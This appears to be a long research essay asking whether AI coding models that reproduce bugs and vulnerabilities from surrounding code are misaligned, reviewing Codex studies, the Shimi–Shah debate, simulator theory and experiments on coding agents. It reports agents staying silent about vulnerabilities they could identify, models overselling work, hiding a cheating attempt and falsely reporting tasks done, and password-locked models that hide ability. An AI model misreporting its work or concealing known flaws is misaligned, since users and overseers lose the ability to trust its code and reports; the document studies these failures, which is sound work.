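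Codex's two-to-one ratio of bugs to fixes doesn't by itself show a bias toward buggy code, because the dataset contains only places where a programmer made a mistake. Suppose that 900 places in a project each have a 5 percent chance of a bug and 100 tricky ones each have a 60 percent chance. Programmers will write about 105 bugs, 60 of them in the tricky places. A perfect predictor would give bugs an average probability of 10.5 percent over the whole project, but 36 percent over the places that end up in the dataset. A model can therefore appear strongly biased toward bugs just because researchers tested it where bugs were likely.

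This selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. A perfect predictor would write two bugs for every fix only if most of the bugs came from places where programmers usually make mistakes. But a model can also write the historical bug without predicting a mistake. In many places, the usual line of code is wrong even though it is right in almost all similar code. A model that doesn't understand the exception will write the usual line, just as the programmer did. This lack of skill would produce the same text as a correct prediction about a careless author.

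Jesse and colleagues also compared the likelihoods Codex assigned to its completions. Those that matched a bug were about as likely as those that matched a fix, and both were likelier than the rest of its output. But the bugs and fixes came from different places in the code, so the comparison doesn't show which version Codex would assign a higher likelihood in the same place. Programmers seem to have had trouble spotting the bugs that Codex reproduced, too. Those bugs had taken a median of 265 commits (saved changes to the project) to fix, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix.

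Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, made that comparison on the same bugs. They used five small open models, including three sizes of StarCoder2, because its training data is public and they could check which lines it contained. For 67 percent of the bug-fix pairs, the training data contained neither the bug nor the fix. It contained only the fix for 14 percent and only the bug for 7 percent.

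When neither version was in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 gave the fix a higher average probability per token in 57 percent of pairs. When only the bug was in the training data, the figure fell to 44 percent. Both results are close to even, and they shift towards the version the model had seen, as one would expect of a predictor. Another measure compared the least likely token in each version. The buggy version's was the less likely of the two in 68 to 79 percent of pairs, across the models and conditions for which the researchers report figures.

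But when Al-Kaswan and colleagues had the models write code, the models produced the bug considerably more often than the fix, even where neither was in the training data, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug.

Line length may be a simpler explanation for part of the discrepancy. How often a model writes a line depends on the product of its token probabilities, not on their average or minimum. If a buggy line has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the model writes it 6.3 percent of the time. If the fix has six tokens with a probability of 0.55 each, the model writes it only 2.8 percent of the time, even though its average is higher. The fixes were longer in only a little over half of the pairs, so length can't explain the whole discrepancy. Without the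 total probability of each line, it is premature to conclude that the models gave the correct code a higher probability and that sampling kept them from writing it.

Guo and colleagues have some evidence that such bugs are often not just due to chance in sampling. They generated several completions for each of their Java bugs and kept the one most similar to the others, which should help if errors are rare and scattered. They also tried having a model choose the best completion, and training a separate model to choose. These methods made the output more consistent but didn't significantly reduce the errors.

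Codex may also have treated the surrounding text as evidence of code quality. When Jesse and colleagues inserted one automatically generated comment before the faulty statement, the larger model wrote 5,149 fixes instead of 2,267, while bugs rose only from 4,452 to 5,329. Some of these comments may have revealed the fix, because the researchers generated them from the corrected code. But comments generated from the buggy code also lowered the ratio of bugs to fixes, from 1.96 to about 1.56. Jesse and colleagues suggest that comments of any kind steer Codex towards the more reliable, well-commented code in its training data. The other two families of models they tested did worse with comments generated from the buggy code, so the effect was not universal.

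These studies make it plausible that a base model's bugs partly reflect patterns in its training data. None compares the bug rate after flawed code with the corresponding rate in that data, so they don't show that the amount of copying is correct. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found little difference between the three sizes of StarCoder2. This shows that a larger model isn't always more likely to write bugs, but it doesn't refute Shah's explanation of the widening gap, because the study didn't vary the quality of the preceding code.

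### From good prediction to "not misaligned"

Suppose further work showed that Codex had predicted perfectly. The argument that it was therefore not misaligned would go like this:

1. OpenAI trained Codex only to predict the next token of existing text and code.
2. In existing files, buggy code tends to follow buggy code.
3. Codex's buggy completions reflect that tendency accurately.
4. A model that does its training task well is not misaligned.

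Therefore Codex is not misaligned.

The first premise is true of Codex, though not of post-trained models. We are now granting the second and third, which are the factual claims, so the argument depends on the fourth, which has awkward consequences. A cleaning robot rewarded for every gram of dust it picks up might learn to empty its bag onto the floor and collect the same dust again. It would be doing its training task extremely well, so by the fourth premise it would not be misaligned, yet most people who use the word would call it a textbook case of misalignment.

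### The exchange between Shimi and Shah

This comparison came up in 2021, in the comments on the Alignment Newsletter issue that covered the Codex paper. The reader who called the result "intended behavior", AI safety researcher Adam Shimi, objected to Shah's remark that dangerous systems would "know" how to do what we want but not be "motivated" to do it. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI developed into Codex, seemed to Shimi more like a simulator of the processes that produce text than an agent with goals. Such a model finds the most probable continuation and doesn't work out what the user meant. People who were good at using GPT-3 had learned to write their prompts with this in mind.

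Shah replied that it mattered whether the model "solves my problem", not what it was trained for. Shah asked whether Shimi would also refuse to call an agent misaligned when its designers had specified the wrong reward, since that agent too had learned to maximise the reward rather than work out what its designers meant.

Shah also denied assuming that Codex had goals. Google Maps "knows" about traffic without being an agent, and saying that Codex isn't motivated to help us doesn't imply that it is motivated to do something else.

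Shimi accepted the point about "know" but still found "motivated" confusing. Saying that GPT-3 isn't trying to kill me suggests that "trying" is the right way to think about GPT-3, even though it doesn't mean that GPT-3 is trying to kill anyone else.

Shimi then explained that part of the disagreement arose because the original comment used "misalignment" to mean *inner* misalignment, in which a trained model pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Shimi agreed that it is also misalignment when the reward is wrongly specified, so that the training itself rewards the wrong thing.

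The Codex result still felt different to Shimi because it was so obvious. Misspecified rewards usually produce surprising behavior, since the agent finds a loophole that its designers overlooked. But anyone who knows that Codex predicts the most probable next token would expect it to follow buggy code with buggy code. Shah replied that obviousness shouldn't settle the matter, because a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would obviously be bad, and we would still call it misaligned.

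Shah defines alignment as creating a model that is motivated to help us, so even a model with no motivation at all counts as misaligned. Shah thought, without high confidence, that a model capable enough to be dangerous should have the motivation to help. Shimi saw an advantage in a model with no motivation, because it wouldn't be motivated to do what we don't want, and we could change its behaviour by changing the prompt. If larger models stayed like this, researchers might be able to use them safely for alignment work. Shah replied that nobody knew whether they would, and Shimi agreed.

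The person who wrote most of the Codex paper's appendix on alignment then asked whether it also ascribed too much agency to the model. Shimi, who had been responding to Shah's summary, read the appendix and had no objection, because the quotation marks around words like "chooses" and the plain definitions behind them made the meaning clear enough. Shimi also accepted Shah's argument, agreeing that "misalignment is the right term". Shimi now described Codex as having a form of proxy alignment, in which a system pursues a stand-in for what we really want. Shimi considered this not ideal, but much better than deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to hide other goals.

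Shimi changed his position on the terminology but kept his view of how the model works. By the end, both agreed that Codex was continuing text as it had been trained to, that it need not have any goals, and that this still counted as misalignment.

### Language models as simulators

Shimi's picture of the model later became a popular way to think about language models. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed a version of it in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, drawing on a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. They distinguish the simulator, which is the base model and the software that samples from it, from its simulacra, which are the characters that appear in the text. The simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though a character can seem to have them.

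The distinction resembles the one between the laws of physics and the things that obey them. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and a student who passes, and nobody concludes that the laws got the failing student's answers wrong. Similarly, one model can write like a careful programmer in one file and a careless one in the next.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't commit to one the way a person would. If the player gives up and regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The researchers describe this as keeping a range of possibilities open and narrowing it as the conversation goes on. On this view, a code model never settles on one author either. In the worked example, it starts with a mixture of 70 percent careful authors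 and 30 percent careless ones, and three buggy functions shift the mixture to 98 percent careless.

This picture helps explain why people disagree about ability. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a simulator can do everything that any of its possible characters can do, and perhaps more. A programmer who misunderstands `range` can't write `sum_squares` correctly except by luck, but the model imitating this programmer can, because it does so when it imitates someone better. The capability-limit reading is therefore true of the imagined author, but the misalignment reading is about the model, whose abilities seem more relevant because the user is working with the model and never asked for that author.

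Some critics of the word "simulator" prefer "predictor", because predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. If a web page gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves, its author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the page has to factor the product. Similarly, it may help in predicting a particular programmer's next mistake to know both the correct code and how that programmer tends to depart from it. A model that predicts mistakes this well probably has the skill to avoid them. Other critics say the simulator view adds little to "it predicts the next token" and doesn't explain how a model arrives at any particular output.

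On the simulator view, a model has no goals that could conflict with the user's, but this may not excuse it for repeating a bug. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says that the role-play account lets us use human terms for models "with a degree of impunity". But Shanahan and colleagues also point out that when role-play affects the real world, through the user or through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look unimportant. For example, a bug that makes a payment system charge customers twice has the same effect whether it came from a confused programmer or from a model imitating one well.

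### One behaviour and two standards

The misalignment and correct-prediction readings describe the same behaviour but use different standards to assess it. The first compares the output with what the user wants, and the second compares it with what the training rewarded. Both verdicts can be right, because the output can match what the training rewarded without being what the user wants.

A model can also predict poorly and still give the user what they want. One that copies bugs far more often than its training data warrants would serve the user well in the file of deliberately broken functions for testing a bug-finding program, because the user wants another bug there.

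For some users the two standards coincide. A researcher studying how often programmers repeat their mistakes might use a base model to generate typical continuations of buggy files, and a model that always wrote correct functions would ruin the study. So if "misaligned" refers to what a user wants, whether a predictor is misaligned depends on who is using it and for what.

The capability-gap definition judges the model by the user's standard. Someone who prefers "misaligned" to mean "departs from its training objective" isn't making a factual error, but there are good reasons to side with Shah. If success at the training task ruled out misalignment, a system that succeeded at the wrong task could never count as misaligned, yet designers giving a system the wrong task is one of the main concerns about misalignment. The user's standard is also more useful to the user, who needs to know whether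 to trust the code.

But those who defend the behaviour as correct prediction are also right that it is no evidence that Codex had a hidden aim or was holding back its best work out of hostility. "Misaligned" can suggest both to people who know the word from discussions of dangerous AI. If the prediction was accurate, the word should mean only that the model was trained to do something other than what the user wanted.

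### Who is at fault

Calling a model misaligned doesn't settle what is at fault. If Codex gave each bug its true probability, it is hard to fault the model for doing what its training rewarded. The fault more plausibly lies with the training objective, which rewards predicting bugs wherever programmers wrote them. Many AI safety researchers would call this *outer* misalignment, meaning that the objective differs from what people want. If Codex copied more bugs than the data warranted, there was a second fault, because the model also predicted badly.

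But people choose the objective, and next-token prediction is a sensible way to model existing code. The mismatch with the user's wishes arises when someone offers the resulting model as a programming assistant. Those who do this also set the temperature, decide what goes into the prompt, and tell users what to expect. Codex was a precursor of the model behind GitHub Copilot, which many programmers used to write working software. Chen and colleagues warned that Codex's suggestions could look correct without doing what the user intended, and that novices in particular might rely on them too much.

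A user who supplies buggy code shares the blame if they know both that the code is buggy and that the tool will continue in the same way. The programmer who asked for `sum_squares` knew neither, and people often want an assistant because they can't find all their own mistakes.

Correct prediction is a much weaker excuse for a post-trained model, because its developers have also rewarded it for following instructions and giving good answers. If it still copies a bug that the user would want it to avoid, it may be falling short of its developers' aims as well as the user's. Either post-training didn't fully override the habit of copying learned from prediction, or it rewarded something slightly different from working code, such as code that looks right to the person rating it.

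## Coding agents that copy vulnerabilities they can recognise

Current coding agents run on post-trained models, so correct prediction is a much weaker excuse for them than it was for Codex. Someone defending an agent that copies a flaw might instead argue that it was following the project's conventions, as developers usually want, and that it was reasonable to trust code already in use. A capability limit is also a less plausible explanation if the agent can point out the flaw when asked.

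The most direct evidence comes from ETH Zurich, where Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker can exploit.

### Identical tasks in secure and insecure repositories

In the first of two experiments, an agent had to write a web backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The agent was given a short description and a detailed specification of the requests the backend should answer. Sun and colleagues asked for backends for 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks, making 96 tasks.

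The repository already contained up to five finished applications that the new one didn't depend on. Sun and colleagues made a secure and an insecure version of each finished application by adding or removing small patches, such as one that stops users from reading files outside a permitted folder. Both versions passed the same functionality tests. Agents also attempted every task with no other applications in the repository. An attempt succeeded if the new application passed its functionality tests and withstood a set of real attacks.

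The second experiment used 20 places in five open-source C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg, where the code had once contained a memory-safety error, which lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Sun and colleagues blanked out the code at each place and described what it should do, without mentioning the danger. Similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety checks in one version of the repository and lacked them in the other. An attempt counted as a success if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original error didn't crash it. This test is lenient, because code that did the wrong job could still pass.

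Each pair had the same task, instructions and tests, so a consistent difference in results must come from the security of the rest of the code in the repository. The agents may have seen these public projects in training, and in 64 percent of runs GLM 5.3's reasoning included statements that it recalled the original code. But the same memories were available in both versions of a repository, so they can't explain a gap between the versions.

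One task comes from OpenSC, a smart card project. The agent had to build a file path by adding two bytes to the end of an existing path. Another function in the project already did this for a different type of card, and in the secure repository it first checked that the path had room for two more bytes. GPT-5.6 Sol found this function in both repositories and reused its logic, so it included the check only in the secure one. The version without the check crashed.

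### How much the other code mattered

In the backend experiment, insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the rate by an average of 4.4 points, which accounts for more than half of the gap between secure and insecure neighbours.

The effect was much larger in the C and C++ projects. The five agents' success rates were 25 to 49 percentage points lower in the insecure repositories, and 35.4 points lower on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91 percent to 42 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger here because agents have to read the surrounding code to do the task at all.

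For the same reason, the C and C++ tasks have no neutral version without related code, so we don't know how much of the 35 points comes from insecure code doing harm and how much from secure code helping. The OpenSC case suggests secure code could help considerably, since the agent only had to copy the check.

Sun and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt. Telling agents to follow the repository's structure and style widened the gaps in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or giving them a general reminder to follow good security practice, narrowed the gaps to between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 68 percent of attempts in the insecure repositories and all attempts in the secure ones.

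In the backend experiment, the warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code, compared with the instruction to follow existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code of any kind, but a user would want them to follow only the good patterns.

### Copying a pattern or imitating a careless author

If an agent treats flawed code as a sign of a careless author, as in the earlier calculation about careful and careless programmers, then any kind of flaw should make the agent's own code worse. For example, an application that lets attackers tamper with its database should also make the agent more likely to leave files unprotected.

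Sun and colleagues tested this by surrounding each backend task with applications whose vulnerabilities couldn't occur in the new one. Making the surrounding applications insecure changed the results only slightly and in no consistent direction, even when the prompt told agents to follow existing style. In a further test, they made the surrounding applications insecure in one way at a time. The agents' code usually became more vulnerable in the same way, especially when the surrounding applications mishandled file paths, stored credentials badly or let attackers insert scripts into web pages. Other kinds of vulnerability changed little.

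This looks more like copying specific patterns than drawing conclusions about the author. However, AI models had written the neighbouring code and the researchers had repaired it until it passed every functionality test, so it wasn't typical careless work and may have looked competent apart from the missing safeguards. Relevant flaws also made a difference of only a few points in this experiment, so it could have missed a weaker effect from general carelessness.

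The finding doesn't rule out every form of the correct-prediction reading either. A good predictor would also expect specific flaws to recur, as with the programmer who misunderstands `range`. But a simpler explanation is that an agent searching a repository for code similar to its task finds a relevant function and uses it as a template, including its omissions.

### What the agents answered afterwards

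Sun and colleagues asked three agents two follow-up questions after the agents had reproduced the target bug in an insecure C or C++ repository. They used three runs of each task, or at most 60 attempts per agent. In one copy of the conversation, they asked the agent to review its new code and say whether it contained any bugs, and in another, to explain why it had written the code that way.

Sun and colleagues counted a review only if it identified the specific bug. They counted an explanation only if the agent said it had followed another part of the project and that part did have a similar vulnerability. They also checked whether agents had warned the user about the bug in their final message, before anyone asked. The last column of the table gives these results, which cover a larger set of vulnerable attempts.

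| Model | Identified the bug when asked to review | Said it had followed similar code | Warned the user unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, the agents identified the bug in 69.9 percent of cases and attributed their choice to similar code in 76.5 percent. Both questions concerned the same attempts, so the agents must have done both in at least 46 percent of them. Two other agents, which did not get the follow-up questions, rarely gave warnings either. Claude Opus 5 gave one in 5.9 percent of its vulnerable attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

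An agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do in a similar case. Explanations from all 18 models helped, but between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The tasks were simple two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, so the figures may differ for code. Redwood Research doubts that asking Claude Opus 4.5 why it stopped work early reveals much more than asking another AI to read the transcript.

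The experiment supports part of what the agents said. Changing the similar code changed what they wrote, so that code did influence them. It is still uncertain why they followed it. An agent that says it was keeping to the project's conventions may have weighed consistency against security, or it may have copied the nearest example and come up with that reason afterwards.

### Recognising a bug is easier than avoiding it

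Asking an agent whether a piece of code contains bugs makes them easier to find, because the agent has only a short passage of finished code to check and a hint that something may be wrong with it. Redwood Research describes a model that took a request to look for issues as a hint that an issue existed, and kept asking where it was when there was none. An agent that is still writing code has to think of the danger without being prompted, while also getting everything else to work.

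Sun and colleagues didn't put the review question to agents that had written secure code, so we don't know how often those agents would have reported a bug that wasn't there. Older models often reported bugs in correct code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) showed three models correct HumanEval solutions and asked whether each solution met its description. The models wrongly rejected 22 to 48 percent of them, and GPT-4o rejected 89 percent when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. Vague complaints wouldn't have counted in the ETH Zurich study, but an agent that listed every check a function might need would often name the right one.

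Current agents seem to be more accurate. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), agents searched 20 repositories for bugs. A panel of AI judges, checked against a human grader, confirmed about 85 percent of the reports it assessed. But agents told to audit a whole repository found less than 1 percent of the 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers went on to fix. Dividing each repository into small groups of files, with a separate session for each, raised the best result to 20.8 percent.

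The figure is low partly because agents and maintainers notice different bugs. It also suggests that flaws are much harder to find when nobody has said where to look. An agent may copy a function without noticing that it lacks a check, even if it can see that the check is missing from its own new code when asked.

However, an agent may judge its own work too generously when asked about it in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code changes and then rate how likely the changes were to be correct. They measured how well the ratings separated changes that passed the tests from those that failed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model saw the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was in its own previous message, and 0.89 when it rated the code in the same message. Just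 telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Sun and colleagues asked their question in the original conversation, so the same model might have recognised more of the bugs in a new one.

How well self-review works also depends on the model. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) studied models converting programs from Python 2 to Python 3, where dividing one whole number by another gives a different result. Across all the models, self-review caught about 68 percent of the changes in meaning they introduced. But one model approved every error it made, while the model that made the most errors caught all of them. Some reviews correctly described the difference between the two versions of Python and then approved code that ignored it. A model's ability to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that it can apply the rule, even when reviewing the relevant line.

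*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that reviewing their own drafts had opposite effects on Claude and Codex (the current OpenAI agent, not the 2021 model). The paper suggests this happened because one model had already checked more of its work while writing, so a review had less to add.

### Bugs that nobody set an example for

Even with no flawed example to copy, agents write bugs they can recognise. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of AI-generated code in general, gave 89 programs with formally proven vulnerabilities back to the models that had written them. The models identified 70 of them (78.7 percent) as vulnerable, close to the figure from ETH Zurich. The paper calls this difference between writing and reviewing a "generation–review asymmetry". Flawed context may therefore add to an existing problem, in which models don't fully use what they know about security while they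 write.

The clearest measurement of this problem for ordinary bugs is *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Patel and colleagues collected 212 cases in which developers changed an open-source project and later had to repair a defect the change had introduced. They gave an agent only the original task, then ran the tests from the later repair to see whether the agent had avoided the defect.

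Across 11 models, agents completed the first task in 60.7 percent of cases, but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8 percent. In one case, a change made a Python library read a generator twice. A generator can supply its values only once, so the second read returned nothing. The eventual fix was one line, but all 11 models missed the problem.

Five of the models then received a description of the defect and had to repair it. They succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases, compared with 19.9 percent in which they had avoided the defect when completing the original task. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty is in identifying the defect, not fixing it.

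That comparison shows that the agents can program the repair, but describing the defect tells them what they had failed to think of. A better test of whether they could have avoided it is to ask them to be careful without naming it. When the prompt asked agents to consider edge cases and missing details, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 18.4 to 31.6 percent and Claude Opus 5's rose from 24.5 to 32.6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 17.0 to 13.7 percent. Having Opus 5 review its finished work raised its rate to 35.9 percent, but the share of original tasks it completed dropped from 77.8 to 68.4 percent. The agents could therefore avoid some defects without being told what they were, but they still failed to avoid most of them.

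These cases were probably harder than usual, since the human developers had also missed each defect. The repairs followed after a median of 88 days.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, calls the general pattern a "knowledge–actuation gap". Models usually know the relevant security principles but often fail to turn them into working code that resists attack. The survey adds that building a whole application also takes skill in software construction, so teaching models more about security wouldn't be enough to close the gap. This explanation favours the capability-limit reading, because a model may lack the skill to turn a principle into working code.

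### Knowledge, behaviour and the capability-gap definition

Sun and colleagues describe their finding as a "misalignment between knowledge and behavior". They mean a mismatch between what an agent knows and what it does, which doesn't always amount to misalignment under the capability-gap definition. A chess player who solves puzzles about a certain trap may still fall into it during a game, and most people would say that the player needs more practice. We need evidence for both of the definition's conditions before we can count the agents as misaligned.

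Recognising the bug afterwards is better evidence that the agent meets the capability condition than success in the secure repositories, where the agent could copy the check from the similar code. An agent that has identified a missing length check can probably add one, although Sun and colleagues didn't ask for a repair. But recognising the bug doesn't show whether the agent could have thought of the check while writing the code.

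The security reminder provides the best evidence that some failures don't come from a lack of ability. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42 to 68 percent with the insecure code still in the repository, without naming the bug or supplying the check. A similar instruction helped only a little in the Codex experiment. It is less clear why 32 percent of Sol's attempts still failed. Some of those tasks may have been too hard for the agent in that repository, or the reminder may have been too vague to bring out an ability the agent had.

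We can reasonably assume that the discrimination condition holds here. The original task descriptions don't mention security, but hardly anyone working on FFmpeg wants it to crash on a malformed file. When asked only whether their code contained bugs, the agents usually reported the missing check, which suggests they could tell it was unwanted. Even when the user explicitly asked for secure code in the reminder, every agent did worse in the insecure repositories. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the agents could also tell when a user does want vulnerable code, perhaps for a security course.

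So the definition probably applies to a substantial share of these failures, particularly those that a general reminder would have prevented. But an agent may have written vulnerable code unknowingly, by copying a function without considering whether it was safe, and recognised the problem only when someone asked. That agent would still be misaligned under the definition, though perhaps not in Christiano's sense.

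The defence that the agent was right to trust existing code is also partly reasonable. A human developer might copy a function from a respected project without examining it, and the study did not compare the agents with humans. But the defence is weaker when the user has warned the agent about bugs in the existing code, and even then none of the agents overcame the problem completely.

### "Misaligned" as a word for everyday failures

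By 2026, many researchers were using "misaligned" for ordinary failures of coding agents, often without asking whether the agent could have done better. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and agents. They counted a breakdown as misalignment if the developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. An AI model found 16,118 such episodes, and two human experts judged 93 percent of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

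The agent violated an explicit constraint in 38 percent of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27 percent, misreported its own work in 23 percent and wrote faulty code in 18 percent. Some episodes fell into more than one category. Misalignment became less common over time, but constraint violations and misreporting made up a growing share of it.

Unlike the capability-gap definition, this one includes an agent that misunderstood a vague request or lacked the skill to write the code, but leaves out every flaw that the developer didn't notice or corrected without comment. A vulnerability copied from elsewhere in the repository would often go uncounted, since the agent rarely mentions it and the code appears to work.

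In its April 2026 post, Redwood Research calls current AI systems misaligned in a "mundane behavioral sense" because they oversell their work, fail to mention problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. One model was combining several attempts at a task and didn't mention that one of them was cheating to get a better score. When asked, it said so immediately. Another model ran a setup script that failed, then reported that the job was done. The agents in the ETH Zurich study behaved similarly when they said nothing about a bug they could identify on request.

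Redwood Research suspects that training rewarded these models for appearing to succeed on tasks that were hard to check, and doesn't think they are pursuing a hidden plan. Those rewards might explain why agents don't mention their mistakes, but they don't explain why agents copy vulnerabilities. If an agent had learned only to make its code look finished, we wouldn't expect it to include a safety check when similar code has one and leave it out when similar code doesn't.

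According to the post itself, its evidence comes mostly from one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks that were harder and less easily checked than most users' work. It also notes that alignment and capability problems were often difficult to separate.

Evan Hubinger judged models of the same period more favourably. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, he wrote in November 2025 that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He accepted that models had cheated in training and behaved badly in tests, but considered these easy versions of the problem because people could still detect them and train against them. He expected the serious difficulties to come with models that hide their misalignment or do work too complex for people to check.

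Despite their different wording, neither Hubinger nor Redwood Research thinks that everyday failures show a coherent hostile goal, and both worry about work that people can't easily check. They differ over how much weight the everyday failures deserve. Redwood Research says that a human colleague who behaved like these models would seem pathologically dishonest, and expects the problem to persist longest where checking is hardest. Copied vulnerabilities are only sometimes easy to check. Sun and colleagues could prove that each one existed because they already had an input that would trigger it, but a developer reviewing new code usually doesn't have one.

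## Which experiments could separate the three readings

An agent that leaves out a length check because similar code lacks one may have been unable to think of the check in that repository, or it may have been able to and followed the similar code anyway. Comparing results from flawed and clean context can't distinguish these cases, because all three readings predict worse code after flawed code. The six tests in the table are more specific and can distinguish them. An asterisk marks those that Chen and colleagues or Sun and colleagues have run, at least in part.

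| Test | Misalignment reading | Capability-limit reading | Correct-prediction reading | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but correct code before the task | Little harm | About as much harm as buggy code | Harm only if odd code goes with bugs in real files | Buggy code may not look odd to the model |
| Flaws that could recur in the new code, compared with flaws that couldn't* | Fits either result | Equal harm if flaws confuse the model | Most harm from flaws that could recur | Those flaws are usually in more relevant code |
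| An explicit request for correct code* | Some recovery, though the model may ignore the request | Little recovery | Recovery only as far as such requests go with better code in real files | The request may help in clean files too |
| Fine-tuning on a few correct answers in flawed files | Fast recovery that carries over to new flaws | Slow recovery, limited to the flaws in the examples | Fast recovery, because the examples change what to expect | The model may learn new skills, or learn to ignore the file |
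| Larger models* | The gap persists or grows | The gap shrinks | The gap approaches the one in real files | Small models have few correct answers to lose |
| Bug rate after k bugs, compared with the rate in real files | No prediction | More bugs than in real files | The same rates | Nobody knows about every bug in real files |

The misalignment and correct-prediction readings often imply the same result, since they differ mainly in the standard used to judge the model. Most of these experiments therefore test the capability-limit reading. The comparison with real files checks whether the model predicts as well as the correct-prediction reading requires.

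### Odd code and unrelated flaws

To test whether strange code makes the model write worse code even when the strange code works, an experimenter could rewrite the three functions in the invented file so that they return the right answers but look bizarre, with meaningless names, loops that count backwards and steps that cancel out. The model would then write `sum_squares` after clean, bizarre or buggy functions. If it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts after clean functions, 85 percent after bizarre ones and 35 percent after buggy ones, strangeness would explain only a small part of the drop from 90 to 35 percent.

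For a fair comparison, the bizarre code has to surprise the model at least as much as the buggy code does. It may not need to be very strange, because a line like `for i in range(1, n)` is common in working programs and the buggy file may hardly surprise the model. The experimenter can measure surprise with the loss used in training, averaged over the file's tokens, and choose working rewrites that score at least as high as the buggy versions. Huang and colleagues' random comments don't settle the question, because those comments contained ordinary code.

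A moderate drop after bizarre code would be harder to interpret, because people who write roundabout code may also write more bugs. If they do, a good predictor should expect more bugs after such code.

If flawed code confuses the model, a flaw should do harm even when it couldn't recur in the new code. Sun and colleagues found little such harm, but the flaws were in applications that had less in common with the task, so the agents may have used them less. Another comparison in the study partly addresses this doubt. There, the neighbouring applications faced the same danger as the new application and handled it safely, but had a different kind of flaw. The agents' handling of the shared danger changed little, and in no consistent direction. However, the agents had a safe example to copy, which could have hidden a general decline in care.

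Sun and colleagues also varied the number of neighbouring applications while telling the agents to follow the existing style. For all three agents, five insecure neighbours did more harm than one did, and five secure neighbours helped more than one did. Having more code to read might explain the extra harm but can't explain the extra help.

### Asking for correct code and training on it

If a model writes good code when given a general request for correctness, it was able to write it. Sun and colleagues' security reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by 26 percentage points in the insecure C and C++ repositories and by 9 in the secure ones. The larger gain in the insecure repositories suggests that the reminder countered the effect of the flawed code and didn't just make the agent more careful everywhere. But the agent reached 100 percent in the secure repositories, so it couldn't have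 gained more than 9 points there. Harder tasks would give a fairer comparison.

A failed request is weak evidence of inability, because a different wording might have worked. For GLM 5.3 and both Claude models, the security reminder narrowed the gap between secure and insecure repositories more than the warning about existing bugs did. For the two OpenAI models, the warning narrowed it more. In the backend experiment, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached with no neighbours, but Sol did no better with the warning than with no instruction. Experimenters should therefore choose several wordings in advance and report the results for each.

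Fine-tuning could test ability more directly. The experimenter would take problems that the model solves after clean code, put buggy functions before them, and train the model on correct answers. Training on 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples could show how quickly the model recovers. The test should use different kinds of bugs from the training, such as swapped variables if the model was trained on files with off-by-one errors. Fast recovery on the new bugs would be strong evidence that the model already had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues saw recovery from a single example in their password-locked models, but they had trained those models to hide their ability when the prompt lacked a password.

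This test needs some controls:

- The model should also attempt problems after clean code. If it improves there as well, it may have learned something new about programming.
- The flawed files should contain harmless conventions, such as a naming style, that the user wants the model to keep. If it stops following these, it has learned to ignore the file.
- Some files should call for a bug, like the one for testing a bug-finding program. A model that always writes correct code after the training hasn't learned to work out what the user wants.

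Fast recovery would count against the capability-limit reading but not against the correct-prediction reading. The training examples all show correct code following buggy code, so a good predictor should learn to expect correct code there.

### Whether larger models copy more

The Codex result was mixed on whether larger models cope better with flawed context. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of cases in which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, points out that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller ones did. But the gap between a model's results after clean code and after buggy code grew with model size. So a user with a buggy file was better off with the larger model, even though it left more of its ability unused. *Inverse Scaling* classes the result as "unwanted imitation" and explains it as Rohin Shah does.

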